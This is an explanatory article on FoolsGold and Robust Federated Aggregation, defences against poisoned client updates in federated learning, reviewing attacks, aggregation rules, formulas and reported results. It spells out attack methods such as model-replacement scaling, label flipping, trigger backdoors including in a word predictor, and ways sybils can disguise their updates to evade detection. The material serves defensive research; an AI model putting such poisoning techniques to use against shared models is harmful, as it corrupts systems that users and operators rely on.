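# FoolsGold and Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA): two defences against poisoned updates in federated learning

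## Federated learning and how its updates can be poisoned

FoolsGold and Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA) are two methods for protecting federated learning against participants who try to corrupt the model. Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that never leaves the devices or organisations that hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. For example, a keyboard that suggests the next word learns best from what people actually type, which includes passwords and private messages. So the phone keeps the text, trains a copy of the model on it, and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model.

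The participants, or clients, can be phones, companies or data centres. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cross-device systems, which have very many small clients, from cross-silo systems, which have a few large ones. A cross-device system can have ten million clients or more, of which 100 to 1,000 take part in a given round, according to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

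Federated learning is attractive because it keeps clients' data private, but this also makes it easy to abuse. The server cannot see a client's data, so it cannot check whether the client trained honestly. FoolsGold and RFA both act when the server combines the clients' updates.

### One round of training

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the model's current parameters, w, the numbers that define the model. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch, and repeats. It ends up with slightly different parameters. The difference between these and w is the client's update, Δ. The server adds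 a weighted average of the updates to the old model:

w′ = w + (n₁/n)Δ₁ + (n₂/n)Δ₂ + … + (nₘ/n)Δₘ

n₁ is the number of training examples that client 1 holds, and n is the total for the m clients in the round. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Some studies of attacks give every client the same weight instead. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed* that equal weights stop a malicious client from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

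An update is a vector with one number for each model parameter. One of the image classifiers in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, so each of its updates has that many numbers. The vector's length, or norm, measures how much the update would change the model, and its direction shows which parameters would go up and which would go down. The server can compare two updates by the distance or the angle between them; RFA relies on distances, and FoolsGold relies on angles.

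Honest updates differ, often by a lot, because the clients' data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are a random draw from the same pool. Federated data are usually non-IID. One hospital sees mostly heart patients and another mostly cancer patients; phones in cities and in the countryside take different photographs; some people type far more than others. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) tests an extreme case on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by giving each honest client examples of a single digit. Such clients' updates push the model in quite different directions, and only the average reflects all the digits. Any defence that looks for odd updates may therefore mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker.

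### Why one bad update is enough

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and four clients of equal weight take part in a round. Three honest clients send (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). If the fourth is also honest and sends (2, 2), the average is (2, 2). If the fourth is instead an attacker who wants the average to be (−10, 5), the attacker sends (−46, 14). The four vectors then add up to (−40, 20), and a quarter of that is (−10, 5). The attacker could produce any other average just as easily.

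In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single attacker can force a weighted sum of updates to any value it chooses, provided the attacker's weight is not zero. To force the result U on an equal-weight average of n updates, the attacker sends n times U, minus the sum of the other updates. Adding honest clients does not help, because the attacker can send a larger update. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs that someone must corrupt to move an aggregate arbitrarily far. An average has a breakdown point of 0, because corrupting one input out of n is enough, and that fraction approaches zero as n grows.

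The proof assumes that the attacker knows all the other vectors, which a real client does not. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that the attacker can do without this knowledge. Once the shared model has nearly converged, honest clients have little left to correct, and their updates roughly cancel out when the server adds them up, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero. In an attack called model replacement, the attacker trains a model X that does its ordinary job well but also contains some planted behaviour, then multiplies the difference X − w by the number the server will later divide by, which is 10 for ten clients of equal weight. The averaging undoes the multiplication, and the new shared model is approximately X.

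Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of them active in each round. After a single attacker took part in one round, the model made the planted error on almost 100% of the attacker's test images, and its other answers were unaffected. The error then faded as honest clients went on training. Training on doctored data without scaling the update did not plant the error in a single round. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, model replacement needed 8 malicious clients to produce the planted behaviour half the time, while doctored data alone needed 400.

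### Kinds of poisoning

Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model perform badly overall. Sun and colleagues regard these attacks as easier to detect than targeted ones, because the damage shows up as soon as anyone tests the model. Targeted poisoning causes specific errors chosen by the attacker and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

The simplest targeted attack is label flipping. In Fung and colleagues' version, malicious clients train on images of the digit 1 labelled as 7, so that the shared model learns to classify 1s as 7s. A backdoor is a narrower attack that makes the model give the attacker's answer only on chosen inputs, often ones that contain a trigger. In the same study, the trigger was one white pixel in the bottom-right corner of the image, meant to make the model classify any digit as a 7. Some backdoors need no added mark. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a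 classifier label green cars as birds, and a word predictor finish certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice. A user can set off these backdoors without knowing it.

Poisoning attacks also differ in method. In data poisoning, the malicious client follows the training procedure but uses doctored examples. In model poisoning, it interferes with the training or changes the update before sending it, as in model replacement. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) adds a further level, at which the client also breaks the rules of the protocol that combines the updates. The paper uses the word Byzantine only for this level, although most of the literature applies it to any participant that may send arbitrary messages. RFA is not meant to handle attacks at this level.

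The timing of an attack matters a good deal for defences. A single-shot attack poisons one round with a scaled-up update, which stands out by its length. A multi-shot attack spreads the poisoning over many rounds, using updates that may be no longer than honest ones. In Dao and colleagues' main tests, the attacker controls 10% of all clients for 300 rounds, and each of these clients trains on partly poisoned data whenever the server picks it.

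### Sybils

An attacker can gain influence by sending more vectors instead of longer ones. To do this, the attacker uses sybils, which are clients that one attacker secretly controls. Each sybil that takes part in a round has its own share of the average, so the attacker's influence grows with the number of sybils. In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, recounted by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, two sybils were enough to make the final model classify 96.2% of the 1s as 7s.

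Open enrolment makes it easier for one attacker to control several clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that designers intend federated learning for thousands or millions of users "without restrictions on eligibility", and a system that lets clients join and leave freely is unlikely to detect when ten of them belong to the same person. An operator could require proof that each account belongs to a separate person or device, for example with CAPTCHAs or cryptographic keys built into the hardware. Fung and colleagues assume that such checks are missing or that the attacker can get round them.

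Sybils also differ in how they produce their updates. "Clones" all train on the same data, "act-alikes" train on different data, and "clowns" make up their updates without training. Sybils may act separately or coordinate in every round. Adding more accounts does not give the attacker more information, because every sybil receives the same copy of the shared model and none can see an honest client's individual update.

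### Measuring an attack

Researchers judge a targeted attack by its success rate and the model's main-task accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Main-task accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model gets right. The success rate is easiest to interpret when the attacker's test inputs exclude any whose true label is already the attacker's answer. Otherwise, if the attacker wants every marked digit to be classified as a 7, an unpoisoned model would score about 10%, because about a tenth of the digits are 7s.

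A defence has to do well on both. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, observe that a server that ignores its clients and always outputs zero is immune to attack but useless. The success rate varies from round to round, so a single measurement can be misleading. Dao and colleagues report its average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, its highest value in any round, and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack for which the success rate stays above 50%.

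### Secure aggregation

In many language models, some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so the server could use the non-zero entries of an update to work out which words a person had recently typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, removed this risk with cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 5 and 7 and their mask is 20, they send 25 and −13, and the server adds these to get 12. The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that each masked value looks uniformly random. Since phones often drop out halfway through a round and leave masks uncancelled, the clients also exchange encrypted fragments from which the server can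 rebuild the missing masks. For about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

Secure aggregation hides an attacker's update along with everyone else's. The server receives only the sum of the updates, so it cannot pick out a suspicious one or trace it to its sender. FoolsGold cannot work from the sum alone because it has to compare individual clients. Pillutla and colleagues designed RFA so that the server needs only a few securely computed averages.

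### Rules that serve as comparisons

An aggregation rule is the formula the server uses to combine many updates into one. Researchers usually test FoolsGold and RFA alongside a few other rules designed to withstand bad updates.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, both analysed by Yin and colleagues, combine the clients' updates one parameter at a time. With the first, the server takes the median of each parameter's values. With the second, it discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. On the four vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (−46, 14), the median gives (1.5, 2.5), close to the three honest clients' average of (2, 2). A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives the same result.

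Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps one update and discards the others. If there are n updates and the server expects at most f malicious ones, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and adopts the update with the lowest score. The score must leave out distant updates, because otherwise some attackers could send far-off vectors to shift the centre of the whole group away from the honest clients, and another attacker could place an update at the new centre and have it selected. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove that it is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

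In norm clipping, the server shortens every update longer than M to length M, then averages as usual. With M = 5, the vector (−46, 14) shrinks to about (−4.8, 1.5), and the average of the four updates is about (0.3, 1.9). This average is still wrong, but the attacker can no longer make the error arbitrarily large. In tests on handwritten digits by Sun and colleagues, with one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 largely defeated a model-replacement attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy.

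Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume a limit on the number of malicious clients, and Fung and colleagues object that someone who can create accounts at will can exceed any such limit. Attackers can also evade these rules by keeping their updates close to the honest ones. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) built such an attack to test their own defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, and it reached a success rate of 100% against FedAvg and 99.67% against Multi-Krum.

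### Two opposite suspicions

Fung and colleagues published FoolsGold as a preprint in 2018 and as a conference paper in 2020. It defends against sybils, which are multiple clients controlled by one attacker. Because sybils train towards the same false goal, their updates over many rounds resemble one another more than the updates of honest clients, who hold different data. FoolsGold therefore reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too alike, and the server does not have to guess how many attackers there are.

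RFA appeared as a preprint in 2019 and as a journal paper in 2022. Pillutla and colleagues designed it to limit the influence of updates that lie far from the rest, whether the cause is a broken sensor or an attacker. They replaced the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates. This point stays within a bounded distance of the honest updates as long as corrupted clients hold less than half of the total weight. RFA is designed to restrain updates like the vector (−46, 14), but if only one client sends it, FoolsGold has no near-copy to compare it with. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for cases such as ten sybils sending almost the same update of ordinary length, and there may be no outlier among these updates for RFA to restrain.

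## How FoolsGold turns similarity into weights

In federated averaging, a client's weight depends only on how many training examples it holds. A server that runs FoolsGold ignores that number and sets new weights in every round by comparing the clients with one another. A client that resembles no other gets a weight of 1, and a client that closely matches another gets a weight at or near 0. The clients run the same software as in federated averaging, and the server needs no data of its own.

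*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold as a defence against any number of sybils. Their 2020 conference paper keeps the formulas but narrows the claim to targeted poisoning by sybils that train on the same data and stay in the system.

### The attack it assumes

Fung and colleagues assume an attacker with one specific goal, such as a model that classifies 1s as 7s, and any number of sybils working towards it. The sybils can send any vectors in any round and share information with each other. Several unrelated attackers may run groups of sybils at the same time.

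FoolsGold needs sybils to stay in training because the server keeps a record of each client's past updates, and a sybil that leaves and rejoins under a new name starts with an empty record. Fung and colleagues call such clients "churners" and wrote in 2020 that no attack or defence yet used them. Systopia, the University of British Columbia research lab that created FoolsGold, has since begun studying how malicious clients can damage training by connecting and disconnecting.

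FoolsGold also requires an honest server that sees every client's update and waits for the whole round's updates before combining them. Every class must appear, correctly labelled, in the data of at least one honest client. If no honest client has any 1s, for example, no honest update counteracts sybils that label 1s as 7s, and no rule that uses only the updates can recover the correct label.

Fung and colleagues leave out attackers who scale up their updates because, they argue, methods that check the length of updates already stop them. FoolsGold is therefore not meant to defend against model replacement by a single client.

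The server can't reliably find sybils by looking for identical updates. Two sybils with the same data would send identical updates if every client used all its data at every step, but stochastic gradient descent uses small random batches, so their updates in the same round can point in quite different directions. The attacker can increase this scatter by choosing smaller batches, and the server cannot enforce a batch size. Honest updates scatter too, so an unusual direction in one round isn't evidence that a client is malicious.

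### Comparing two clients

To average out the scatter, the server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. For client i after T rounds, the sum is

Hᵢ = Δᵢ,₁ + Δᵢ,₂ + … + Δᵢ,ᵀ

A simplified case shows why adding up each client's updates over many rounds helps. Suppose each sybil's update consists of a shared part of length 1, which points towards the attacker's goal, and a random part of length 2. Suppose also that the random parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another, which is nearly true of random vectors with thousands of entries. In a single round, two sybils have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. Over T rounds, the shared parts add up to length T, but the random parts add up to only 2√T. The similarity of the two sums is T/(T + 4), which is 0.71 after 10 rounds and 0.96 after 100. Honest clients with different data share much less, so adding up their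 updates doesn't push their similarity towards 1 in the same way.

The history is useful only if the same clients take part repeatedly. If 1,000 of ten million phones take part in each round, the server picks a given phone once in 10,000 rounds on average, so most records would contain one update or none. Fung and colleagues ran most of their experiments without the history, comparing only the current round's updates, and tested the history's effect separately.

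The server then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of clients:

csᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (|Hᵢ| |Hⱼ|)

Here Hᵢ · Hⱼ is the dot product, and |Hᵢ| is the length of Hᵢ. FoolsGold uses cosine similarity because it depends only on direction. If one sybil sends (1, 2) and another sends (10, 20), the distance between the two vectors is about 20, but their cosine similarity is 1. A rule based on distance would miss this pair, even though both updates push the model the same way. Honest updates also vary in length, for example because clients choose different learning rates.

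An attacker can disguise an update's direction, though this is harder than disguising its length. Fung and colleagues' argument in the preprint that changing the direction always makes the attack less effective holds only if every parameter matters to the attack. Suppose two sybils both want to send (1, 2), and the model has a third parameter that doesn't affect its answers. They can send (1, 2, 10) and (1, 2, −10) instead. The cosine similarity falls from 1 to −0.90, and the additions cancel when the server sums the updates.

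FoolsGold's answer is to compare clients only on the parameters that matter. Fung and colleagues divide a model's features into those that an attack must change, those that matter to the model but not to the attack, and those that matter to neither. The server should use the first two groups and ignore the third. It can drop unimportant parameters altogether or give each parameter a weight. With a weight sₖ for parameter k, a weighted cosine similarity can take the form

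csᵢⱼ = Σₖ sₖHᵢₖHⱼₖ / √(Σₖ sₖHᵢₖ² · Σₖ sₖHⱼₖ²)

where Hᵢₖ is the k-th entry of Hᵢ. If the third parameter in the example gets a weight of 0, the two sybils' similarity is 1 again.

### Why the output layer stands in for important features

The server can't observe importance directly, so it judges importance by the size of the parameters in the model's output layer. This layer has a separate set of parameters for each class and calculates the class's score by multiplying them by the features that earlier layers extracted from the input. A large parameter in the output layer therefore affects the prediction directly. A parameter in an earlier layer acts only through the layers after it, and Fung and colleagues left rating its importance to future work.

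For deep networks, FoolsGold compares clients using only the output layer. In SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,000 parameters, this leaves about 5,000 numbers per client.

The output layer is also a sensible choice because its updates show quite clearly which labels a client trained on. For example, an untrained one-layer digit classifier might give each digit a probability of 0.1. If a client trains on an image x with the label 7, gradient descent changes the parameters for 7 in proportion to 0.9x and those for every other digit in proportion to −0.1x. Two sybils that train on images of 1s labelled as 7s will therefore send nearly identical updates, because they share a label and their images are similar.

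An honest client with correctly labelled 1s raises the score for 1 and lowers the score for 7. Its cosine similarity to the sybils is about −0.1. An honest client with real 7s raises the score for 7, as the sybils do, and handwritten 7s look somewhat like 1s, so its update may resemble the sybils' quite closely.

### From similarities to weights

The server now has a similarity for every pair of clients and needs one weight per client. It starts by finding each client's closest match:

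vᵢ = the largest csᵢⱼ over all other clients j

FoolsGold uses each client's maximum similarity to any other client because an average would be much less sensitive. If two sybils with a similarity of 0.98 join a hundred honest clients that resemble no other client, each sybil's average similarity to the others is about 0.01, but its maximum is 0.98. Adding more sybils also can't lower the maximum similarity of those already there.

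The next step protects honest clients such as the one with real 7s. Fung and colleagues call it pardoning. For each client i, the server looks at every other client j, and if j has a closer match than i does, the server reduces i's similarity to j:

if vⱼ > vᵢ, multiply csᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ

The reduction applies only to i's side of the comparison. Suppose an honest client has a similarity of 0.70 to two sybils, and the sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other. The honest client's 0.70 becomes 0.70 × 0.70/0.98 = 0.50, and the sybils keep their 0.98. Pardoning does not help two honest clients that are each other's closest match, because their maximum similarities are equal and the ratio is 1. The server would therefore treat two hospitals with nearly identical patients like two sybils.

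The server then turns similarity into a provisional weight by subtracting each client's largest remaining similarity from 1:

αᵢ = 1 − the largest csᵢⱼ

FoolsGold divides all these weights by the largest, so that at least one client has a weight of 1. Fung and colleagues justify this by assuming that at least one client is honest. The step matters most when there is no attack. If all the clients are honest and each client's highest similarity to any other is 0.5, they all start with a weight of 0.5, and the division raises them all to 1.

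These weights would be enough to stop a few sybils, but not a large number. Sybils that train on random batches rarely reach a similarity of exactly 1, so each would keep a little influence. Fung and colleagues tested an attack with 990 sybils and 10 honest clients. If each sybil kept a weight of 0.02, their combined weight would be 19.8, almost twice that of the honest clients. The attack succeeded when Fung and colleagues left out the step described next.

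That step pushes weights towards the two ends of the scale by means of the logit function, ln(α/(1 − α)):

αᵢ becomes κ(ln(αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5)

The logit is 0 when α is 0.5, strongly negative when α is close to 0, and strongly positive when α is close to 1. Fung and colleagues scale the result by a confidence parameter, κ, which they set to 1 in their experiments. The server then sets any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1. As a result, a sybil with a small provisional weight gets a weight of 0, and an honest client that slightly resembles another client keeps its full weight.

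Finally, the server multiplies each client's update from the current round by its weight and adds the results to the model:

w′ = w + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + αₙΔₙ

The server uses the history only to compute the weights and doesn't add old updates to the model again. It also doesn't ban clients, so a client with a weight of 0 in one round can get a higher weight in a later one.

Unlike federated averaging, this last formula doesn't use the number of examples that a client holds, so an attacker gains nothing by inflating that number. The weights also no longer add up to 1. If ten honest clients each have a weight of 1, the model changes by the sum of their updates, which is ten times the average. An operator who replaces federated averaging with FoolsGold therefore has to divide the sum by some number or use a smaller learning rate.

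### A worked example

Suppose two honest clients, A and B, and two sybils take part in a round. The similarity is 0.98 between the two sybils, 0.05 between A and B, 0.20 between A and each sybil, and 0.10 between B and each sybil.

The maximum similarities are 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.98 for both sybils. Pardoning reduces A's similarity to the sybils from 0.20 to 0.20 × 0.20/0.98, or about 0.04. A's similarity to B stays at 0.05 because B's maximum is lower than A's, so 0.05 is now A's largest similarity. B's similarity to A falls from 0.05 to 0.025 because A's maximum is twice B's. B's similarity to the sybils falls to about 0.01. The sybils' similarity to each other doesn't change.

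| | A | B | Each sybil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum similarity | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| After pardoning | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| Subtracted from 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.02 |
| Divided by the largest | 0.974 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Logit plus 0.5 | 4.14 | infinite | −3.37 |
| Final weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

FoolsGold removes all of the sybils' influence without reducing that of the honest clients. The result here would be the same without pardoning, because A's similarity of 0.20 is too low to reduce its weight.

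Pardoning makes a difference if A resembles the sybils more closely, for example if its similarity to them is 0.70 instead of 0.20 and the other numbers stay the same. Without pardoning, A's weight is 0.30 before the division and 0.33 after it, and the logit formula gives −0.19, so the server discards A's update. With pardoning, A's largest similarity is 0.50, and its final weight is about 0.52. An honest client with 7s would therefore still contribute to the model, at about half its usual weight.

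### How much similarity is too much

With κ = 1, the final weight is 1 when ln(α/(1 − α)) is at least 0.5, so α must be at least e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.62. The weight is 0 when the logarithm is −0.5 or less, so α must be at most about 0.38. If the largest provisional weight is close to 1 before the division, dividing changes little, and α is roughly 1 minus the client's maximum similarity after pardoning. A client then keeps its full weight if its maximum similarity is below about 0.38, and is removed from the round if it is above about 0.62. Between these values, the weight falls almost in a straight line, from about 0.9 at a similarity of 0.40 to 0.5 at 0.50 and about 0.1 at 0.60.

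An honest client whose closest match is a sybil can be more similar to that match before losing weight. When the sybils are almost identical, pardoning roughly squares the honest client's similarity to them. The client therefore keeps its full weight up to an original similarity of 0.61, and the server discards its update only above about 0.79.

The thresholds rise when every client resembles some other client. If m is the largest provisional weight, a client keeps its full weight when its similarity is at most 1 − 0.62m and gets a weight of 0 when its similarity is at least 1 − 0.38m. For example, ten honest clients with similar data might each have a maximum similarity of 0.70 to one another, while some sybils reach 0.98. The largest provisional weight is then 0.30, so the thresholds rise to about 0.81 and 0.89. All the honest clients keep a weight of 1, and the sybils get 0. This helps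 to explain how FoolsGold can work when honest clients' data overlap.

One unusual client can undo this. If one of the ten honest clients has data unlike anyone else's and a maximum similarity of only 0.05, its provisional weight is close to 1, and the thresholds return to about 0.38 and 0.62. The other nine clients still have a maximum similarity of 0.70, but their weights all drop to 0, so the model learns only from the unusual client in that round.

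FoolsGold requires a value for κ but not an estimate of the number of attackers. Fung and colleagues suggest choosing κ according to how the clients' data differ, but their guidance is inconsistent. In the algorithm, κ multiplies the whole expression, so it can't change the point at which the weight reaches 0. Raising κ to 2 moves only the threshold for full weight, from 0.38 to 0.50, which narrows the range of similarities that receive partial weight. The formulas in the paper's appendix give thresholds of about 0.27 and 0.73 for κ = 2, which widen that range. Those formulas would be right if the server divided the logarithm by κ and then added 0.5. The two versions agree at κ = 1, the value used in the experiments.

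The appendix also contains a convergence theorem that depends on these thresholds. Fung and colleagues assume that all the sybils have the same ideal update, so that their summed updates come to point in the same direction and their weights go to 0. They also assume that honest clients stay below the lower threshold and keep a weight of 1. Training then proceeds as if the sybils had never joined, so the usual results for stochastic gradient descent apply. The paper gives a convergence rate of O(1/T²) over T rounds, which is faster than stochastic gradient descent achieves in general. The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes the separation between sybils and honest clients that the defence is supposed to produce, so it gives no guarantee against sybils that deliberately make their updates differ.

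### What the pseudocode leaves out

The preprint's pseudocode puts the division, the logit and the change to the model inside the loop over the clients. Code that followed this literally would divide by the largest weight before computing all the weights, and would add the round's updates to the model once for every client. The 2020 version moves these steps after the loop.

The later version still has gaps. It describes clipping only in the text. The division always gives at least one client an α of exactly 1, and the logit of 1 is infinite, so a program has to handle this case in every round, for example by replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number. Two identical sybils cause the opposite problem, because their α is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

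Negative similarities can also produce invalid weights. Suppose client i's highest similarity to any other client is −0.2, its similarity to client j is −0.9, and client j's own highest similarity is 0.1. Pardoning multiplies −0.9 by −0.2/0.1, which gives 1.8. Client i then gets a provisional weight of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, even though it resembles no other client, and the logit of a negative number is undefined. Negative similarities are common when clients hold different classes, as the digit example showed. Setting them all to 0 before pardoning would avoid the problem.

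Fung and colleagues have released their code, and any working version of FoolsGold has to handle such cases somehow. Two implementations that follow the paper may therefore give different weights to the same clients, so anyone comparing defences should specify which implementation they used.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates, which isn't enough to recover the similarities between them. For example, the server receives (2, 4) whether two clients both send (1, 2) or one sends (2, 0) and the other sends (0, 4). The cosine similarity is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

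Fung and colleagues therefore assume that the operator doesn't use secure aggregation, and they note that any defence in which the server inspects individual updates must assume the same. This weakens the clients' privacy. When FoolsGold uses its history of updates, the server also has to recognise each client across rounds and keep a running total of its updates.

Differential privacy is another way to protect clients. In its local version, each client adds random noise to its update before sending it, to hide the influence of individual examples. The server still receives separate updates, so it can run FoolsGold, but sybils can choose whether to add noise. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) reports that recent defences against model poisoning have difficulty detecting sybils when differential privacy is in use. Noise lowers the similarity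 between any two updates, and a sybil's added noise is less suspicious when noisy updates are expected.

### What the comparison costs

With n clients in a round, the server has to compare n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 clients and 499,500 for 1,000. Each comparison takes more computation as the number of parameters grows, so looking only at the output layer saves work. To keep the history, the server also has to store one summed vector for every client that has ever taken part.

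Fung and colleagues measured FoolsGold's running time with 10 to 50 clients, using a 600-line Python prototype that they hadn't optimized for speed. FoolsGold accounts for 150 of those lines and took less than 1.5 seconds to run even with 50 clients. Computing the similarities took the most time when they trained a small digit classifier on a CPU. When they trained a deep face recognition network on a GPU, training took so long that FoolsGold added almost nothing to the total. They didn't test rounds with hundreds or thousands of clients, but they point to known methods for comparing the angles between many vectors faster.

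## What FoolsGold's authors tested and found

Fung and colleagues evaluated FoolsGold on four classification tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Inputs per example | Classes | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 10 | One layer |
| VGGFace2 | Faces | 7,380 | 150,528 | 10 | SqueezeNet or VGGNet |
| KDDCup99 | Network traffic | 494,020 | 41 | 23 | One layer |
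| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,500 | 10,000 | 50 | One layer |

The one-layer models have one weight for each pair of input and class, which makes 7,840 weights for MNIST and 943 for KDDCup99. VGGNet has 128 million parameters, but Fung and colleagues started from networks already trained on other photographs and used only the photographs of the ten people who had the most. They chose KDDCup99 partly because its classes differ so much in size. Some have 5 examples and others have more than 280,000.

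In the basic set-up, each honest client holds all the examples of one class, so there are 10 honest clients each for MNIST and VGGFace2, 23 for KDDCup99 and 50 for Amazon. This split suits FoolsGold because no two honest clients share a class.

Every client takes part in every round and sends the result of a single training step on a small batch. Training lasts 3,000 rounds for MNIST and KDDCup99, 500 for VGGFace2 and 100 for Amazon. Letting clients take several steps before sending an update, as in federated averaging, made almost no difference in the MNIST tests. The results are averages over five runs. Most runs used neither the history nor the importance weights.

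### Older rules against more and more sybils

The first comparison adds 0 to 9 sybils to the 10 honest MNIST clients. The sybils carry out one of two attacks described earlier: label flipping, in which they all hold the same mislabelled 1s, or the white-pixel backdoor, in which each marks a random sample of all the digits.

In their preprint, Fung and colleagues report that a single label-flipping sybil made the model classify 35.9% of the 1s as 7s under plain averaging. With two sybils, the model got none of the 1s right, but its accuracy on the other nine digits was 88.8%, compared with 90.2% before the attack. Two sybils were enough because only one honest client had any 1s, and an attacker only has to outnumber the honest clients whose data contradict the attack.

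The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all failed as the number of sybils grew. Multi-Krum did especially badly, even though Fung and colleagues told it how many sybils there were, which a real server wouldn't know. With five sybils there are 15 clients, so Multi-Krum scores each update by its distances to its 8 nearest neighbours. If the sybils' updates are nearly identical and all other pairs of updates are equally far apart, four of a sybil's eight neighbours are almost no distance away, while all eight of an honest client's are far away. Multi-Krum then discards the five updates with the highest scores, which all come from honest clients, so that round is missing half the digits.

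The median and the trimmed mean also work against an honest client that is the only one with its digit. Early in training, only the client with 1s raises the parameters that favour the answer 1, and all the others lower them. The trimmed mean discards that client's value as an extreme, and the median leaves it out too. With nine sybils, however, the sybils and the honest client with real 7s make up a majority, ten of the 19 clients. All ten raise the parameters that link the answer 7 to strokes found in both 1s and 7s, so the median of those parameters rises as well.

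FoolsGold withstood both attacks even with nine sybils, and did worst against one.

Fung and colleagues also tried a defence called RONI ("reject on negative influence"), in which the server tests each update on its own data and rejects those that lower the model's accuracy. With five sybils and 10,000 test digits, 14 of the 15 clients got a negative score in every round, including nine of the ten honest ones. Only the honest client with 1s passed. An update from a client trained only on 4s makes the model worse at the other digits, so RONI rejects it.

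### One attacker is harder to stop than 990

Fung and colleagues then ran a set of attacks of different sizes. The smallest had one malicious client and the largest had 990 sybils against 10 honest MNIST clients. In between were attacks by five sybils and by five separate groups of five, each with its own goal. On KDDCup99, the attackers labelled five kinds of network intrusion as normal traffic, all at the same time. FoolsGold stopped nearly all the attacks by groups. Fung and colleagues' conference slides give figures for two of the datasets:

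| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack success | VGGFace2 accuracy | VGGFace2 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – | 78% | – |
| 5 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 990 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 1 attacker | 74% | 23% | 62% | 44% |

Without an attack, FoolsGold was slightly more accurate than plain averaging, which reached 91% and 75%.

A lone attacker is the hardest case because FoolsGold has no near-copy to compare it with. Without other sybils, the attacker and the honest client with real 7s may be each other's closest match. Pardoning doesn't help in that case, so FoolsGold reduces the weight of both, which also lowers accuracy.

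Several results fit this explanation. When a single client tried to plant the white-pixel backdoor, the attack success rate was 0, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model missed many real 7s. In the KDDCup99 test with one attacker, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) describes similar trouble in models that classify graphs, where FoolsGold failed to identify a single malicious client and low weights on honest clients damaged the model's ordinary performance.

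FoolsGold can therefore reduce overall accuracy more than a lone attacker does. Under plain averaging, a single label-flipping attacker left the MNIST model with 60.7% accuracy on 1s and 89.4% on the other digits, or about 86% overall. FoolsGold lowered the attack success rate from 35.9% to 23%, but overall accuracy fell to 74%. Fung and colleagues think other defences, such as Multi-Krum, should handle lone attackers.

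### Other targets, mixed data and small batches

Most of the MNIST attacks aimed to get 1s labelled as 7s, which might have been an unusually easy or hard case, so Fung and colleagues ran the five-sybil attack on all 90 pairs of different digits. The highest success rate was 2%, for 2s labelled as 8s.

They also tried sybils that mixed poisoned examples with correctly labelled ones, or with examples for a second attack that turned 4s into 9s. Mixing makes the sybils' updates less alike, but it also weakens the attack. With 20% to 80% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate never exceeded 0.3% on MNIST and was 0 on KDDCup99 and Amazon.

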